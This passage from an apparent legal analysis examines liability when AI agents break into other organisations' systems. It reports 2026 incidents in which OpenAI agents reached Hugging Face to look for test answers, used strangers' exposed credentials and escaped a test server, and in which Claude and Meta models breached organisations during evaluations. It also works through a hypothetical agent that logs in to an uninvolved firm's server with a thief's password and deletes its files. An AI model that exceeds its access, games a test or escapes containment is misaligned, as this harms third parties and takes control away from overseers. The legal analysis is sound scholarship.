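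Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". The Indian Express reports that he has no plans to sue, although he fears more attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable.

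#### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had breached three organisations since April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Disclosing the breaches does not amount to accepting liability for them.

A model built by Meta hacked another company while Irregular, an independent testing firm, was evaluating the model. The Indian Express reports that Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the test and inadvertently given the model internet access. Irregular did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment, so only Meta's account is public.

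Meta's case is closest to the usual chain of developer and operator. If Meta is right, Irregular made the mistake that let the model reach the internet. But Irregular could reply that a model with internet access should still not break into anyone's systems, and that Meta trained it. The company that Meta's model hacked could sue both firms without settling this argument and leave them to claim against each other, much as a shop that has to pay for selling a faulty product can claim against the manufacturer.

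### What computer-intrusion laws require

Hacking laws are generally written for people who intend to break in. An AI company whose agent breaks into a third party's server may not have intended it and may not find out for weeks.

The main American law is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a victim can usually sue after losing at least 5,000 dollars. Some offences under the Act cover damage caused recklessly or even without fault, but the access itself must still be intentional. The Act also excludes civil claims for negligent software design, so a company cannot use it to sue a developer merely for designing an agent carelessly.

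California's statute, section 502 of its Penal Code, is broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. The words "causes to be accessed" could well describe a company that starts an agent but never accesses the target itself. The company must still act knowingly, which in Californian criminal law means that it must know the relevant facts but need not know that the conduct is illegal. OpenAI would therefore have had to know that its agents were entering other organisations' systems.

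EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish people who intentionally get into an information system without right by breaching a security measure. It also covers intentional interference with systems and data. According to its preamble, a person who acts without criminal intent is not criminally liable, for instance if they do not know that the access is unauthorised.

Under the directive, a company can be liable if a lack of supervision by one of its leaders allowed someone under their authority to commit an offence for the company's benefit. The offender has to be a person, so the rule does not apply to a company that only failed to supervise an AI agent. Member states may pass stricter laws than the directive demands, but where they have not, a company that negligently deploys an agent is outside these offences.

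### Intent, recklessness or negligence

Claimants can try to prove intent from the circumstances. If a company knows that its agents break into systems whenever they run, and runs them again, a court may not believe that the next break-in was unintended. The best evidence against OpenAI is its decision to resume testing on 7 July, when its staff already knew that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken over an internal server. The company's investigators later found that agents had also used strangers' Hugging Face credentials during unrelated work in May. A court would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed this at the time.

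However, the server belonged to OpenAI, and staff had closed the weaknesses they knew of before they restarted the tests. OpenAI reports that the people leading the response did not understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* also argues that OpenAI never intended its models to attack other companies and had taken steps to contain them. These facts make it hard to infer that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Whether OpenAI had knowledge is less clear, because some employees had seen the unauthorised internet use in May. A court would have to decide whether a company "knows" something that one team has seen but the managers in charge have not understood.

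The agents' own reasoning can also be used as evidence of intent, but it is more useful as evidence of carelessness. OpenAI has published a passage in which an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A company that can monitor its agents' reasoning could have stopped them when this passage appeared. Intent is harder to establish because an AI agent is legally a tool, so what it writes doesn't count as anyone's knowledge until a person reads it. If an employee had written the passage in the course of their work, courts would often treat the employer as knowing it too.

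Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, better describes a company that has seen its agents break out and runs them again without adequate repairs. Recklessness is not enough under the CFAA, which requires intentional access. It might be enough in Germany, where criminal law treats a person as acting intentionally if they recognise a result as possible and accept it. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular employee thought the agents might enter other companies' systems and was prepared to let that happen. An employee who sincerely trusted the repairs would not meet this test, because they were at most careless.

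Lawyers interviewed for The Indian Express expect most civil claims to be for negligence. The claimant would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, but not that anyone wanted or expected the break-in. Each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. A developer could perhaps have called the first break-in unforeseeable, but by March 2027 this would be a poor excuse for anyone who runs an agent with similar abilities.

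A negligence claim can still fail. The company may have taken reasonable precautions, and there is no settled standard for how much containment is enough. The company can also argue that others share the blame. For example, OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. American courts also often refuse to award compensation for purely financial loss in negligence cases, and that may include the cost of investigating a break-in that destroyed nothing.

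Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that their conduct did not lead to the injury. The law also does not make an unintended break-in intentional. Negligence therefore seems the best basis for a claim over the 2026 incidents, unless evidence emerges that someone in charge knew which systems the agents were entering.

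### Whose permission counts

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the judges had to decide who accesses a website when an agent visits it for a user. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms of service. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its users had permitted.

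On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set the injunction aside. McCarthy (2026) quotes the main passages of the opinion in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before them, the users accessed Amazon through their own computers, and Perplexity did not access it. The judges found the claim under California's statute unlikely to succeed for the same reason.

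The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the ruling is the first by a federal appeals court on agents under the CFAA. The ruling concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win, and the case has gone back to the district court. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims such as negligence.

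#### Users and owners

A user's permission and a system owner's permission are separate. In 2016 the same appeals court decided a case between Facebook and Power Ventures, a company that logged in to Facebook with passwords users had given it. Jones Day (2026) explains that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though the users had consented, and that the company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after a warning letter.

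The Amazon ruling does not overturn this. The judges distinguished the earlier case because Perplexity was not the one accessing the website. The user's direction therefore affected who was accessing Amazon, but it did not mean that Amazon had consented. The judges added that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's article, points out that this exposes the users to possible claims from Amazon. He also thinks a software company could become the accessing party if it helps its users enough, although nobody knows how much help is enough.

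A security firm's clients often keep data on other companies' systems. A client can share its password for an online accounting service with the operator's agent, but it cannot consent on behalf of the company that runs the service. If that company's terms forbid automated access, the client may be in breach of contract, and the operator may be accessing the service without permission. The operator should therefore ask the client for a list of outside services and check each one's terms before connecting the agent to it.

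#### An agent that nobody sent

Perplexity's assistant went to Amazon because a user told it to. The opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), stresses that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". OpenAI's agents, by contrast, went to Hugging Face without being told to. Their task was to solve a test, and they went there to look for the answers.

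The ruling could help or hurt OpenAI. If the user of a tool is the one who accesses the system, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, because it was the agents' only user. The claimant would still have to prove intent. OpenAI might answer that the judges relied on the user's direction, and that without any direction no person accessed Hugging Face. The opinion leaves some room for this argument, but accepting it would put the most independent agents outside the CFAA. A court could avoid that result by treating the company that started the agent as its user and asking what the company knew.

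### The suits against OpenAI and the FTC inquiry

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026, although Hugging Face is the obvious claimant. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO that he decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

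LASST says that, to its knowledge, no agent has hacked it. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers sue, so LASST relies on the state's unfair competition law, which lets those who have themselves lost money or property seek an injunction over unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argues that it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the incident. In 2023 California's highest court accepted that such a diversion of staff time can be enough, provided the organisation did not spend the time on the lawsuit itself.

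On the merits, LASST claims that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", as Atkins (2026) puts it in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It also cites the new California law that bars defendants from blaming autonomous AI. That law rules out only one possible defence, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's own harm is a few dozen hours of work.

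LASST seeks an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's systems without authorisation, directly or through agents. It does not seek damages. The law already forbids such access, but a company that disobeys a court order can face penalties for contempt. The next claimant would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". On 9 November, Dickinson Wright described the company as contesting it, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December.

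Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. According to Dickinson Wright, he also wants to stop the company from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. He relies on consumer protection law, so he does not have to prove a computer crime. This makes the case less useful to a hacked company, because it concerns what OpenAI told consumers and sold to them. The court does not seem to have ruled on the injunction yet.

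The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It can act against companies that overstate the safety of their products or neglect data security. An investigation is not an accusation, and no charges seem to have resulted from it by early December.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

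On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make companies liable for hacking by their AI agents. The bill would set separate rules for operators and developers, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking | Fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
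| Required knowledge | Knowingly runs the agent | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Likely defence | It used the agent with proper care | The safeguards were reasonable, or it had no reason to know |

Developers could face criminal and civil liability, and Murphy speaks of prison for the heads of big AI companies. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

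The bill would remove much of the difficulty with intent, because it would be enough that an operator ran the agent knowingly, even if they did not intend any particular break-in. It is less clear whose recklessness counts, since software cannot consciously take a risk. Hawley says in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". If this is in the final text, an operator with strict access limits and good monitoring should face little risk of liability.

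The rule for developers depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable". Any developer of a capable coding agent has reason to know that it can hack, because finding faults in software is part of coding. OpenAI knew, since it was measuring this ability when the agents escaped. Courts would then have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, possibly in a criminal trial and without an agreed standard. Developers who release a model for anyone to download would find the rule particularly difficult to meet, because users can remove the model's safeguards.

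RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that the bill would slow American companies in their competition with China, and compares it to making carmakers liable when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison is fair when a criminal directs the agent, and the rule for developers might cover such cases. It does not fit the Hugging Face case, where no criminal was involved and the company that built the agents was also running them.

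Hawley discussed the idea at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about incidents and safeguards. That information would also help claimants, who can hardly prove carelessness without knowing what happened. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

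The bill does not seem to have come to a vote by early December. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the senators would have to introduce it again. The Democrats will then control Congress and may find some Republican support, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But President Trump opposes anything that could hold the industry back. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain. A company that puts an agent into service in January 2027 has to base its plans on existing law.

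### If the invented agent follows an attacker

Suppose the attack on the hosting company in March 2027 is real. A thief copies files from its servers to a server belonging to a small German engineering firm, which the thief has also broken into. The agent finds the password the thief used, logs in to the firm's server and deletes the stolen files. It also deletes some of the firm's own drawings, which cost 60,000 euros to restore.

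The client's permission covers only the client's systems. The client might agree to have its own files deleted, but it cannot authorize anyone to enter the third party's server where they are stored. The thief's password lets the agent log in to that server but does not authorize it to do so.

Whether the operator has committed a crime depends largely on the instructions it gave the agent. If an analyst told the agent to follow the thief and delete the files, the access was intentional, and wanting to help the client does not give the operator a right to enter. If the agent had standing instructions to destroy stolen data "wherever it is", a German prosecutor could argue that the operator had accepted the possibility of a break-in. If the agent was instructed to stay within the client's network and left anyway, intent is unlikely. That would change if the agent had already done the same thing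 in February and the operator had not changed the agent's settings.

An American security firm could not claim a general right to pursue attackers either. Just Security describes a presidential memorandum of August 2026 that plans a programme for private cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Only authorised companies may take part, under federal control. The programme does not cover an operator acting on its own, or entry into the systems of the engineering firm, which is itself a victim.

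The engineering firm would most likely claim compensation from the operator, which chose and ran the agent. Deleting the drawings probably counts as damage to the firm's disk under German law. The firm could argue that the operator was careless to let a security agent connect to any server on the internet and use passwords that nobody had issued to it. If the agent had only looked around the server, the claim would be harder, because the cost of checking the server might be pure economic loss. German law also lets victims claim under statutes that protect them, including the criminal law on hacking, but the victim must show intent if the offence requires it.

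The operator might argue that it was an emergency. German law allows people to damage someone else's property when this is necessary to avert an immediate danger. But isolating the client's own servers would have stopped further copying, and the thief may have had other copies of the data already taken. Even when an emergency justifies the damage, an uninvolved owner can generally demand compensation without proving fault.

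If the operator has to pay the 60,000 euros and the developer's liability is capped at one year's fees, the operator can recover at most 30,000 from the developer. The operator's cap with the client doesn't limit what the engineering firm can claim. If the client had ordered the pursuit, the operator could ask the client to contribute, and the engineering firm might sue the client as well. Insurance may not help much, since liability policies commonly exclude damage the insured caused deliberately.

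The operator should prohibit the agent from entering a third party's systems rather than require a person's approval, because neither the operator nor the client can consent for the engineering firm. The operator should enforce this outside the model, by letting the agent connect only to listed systems and use only the credentials it was given. If an investigation leads to someone else's server, the agent can save the evidence and alert an analyst, who can phone the owner or the police.
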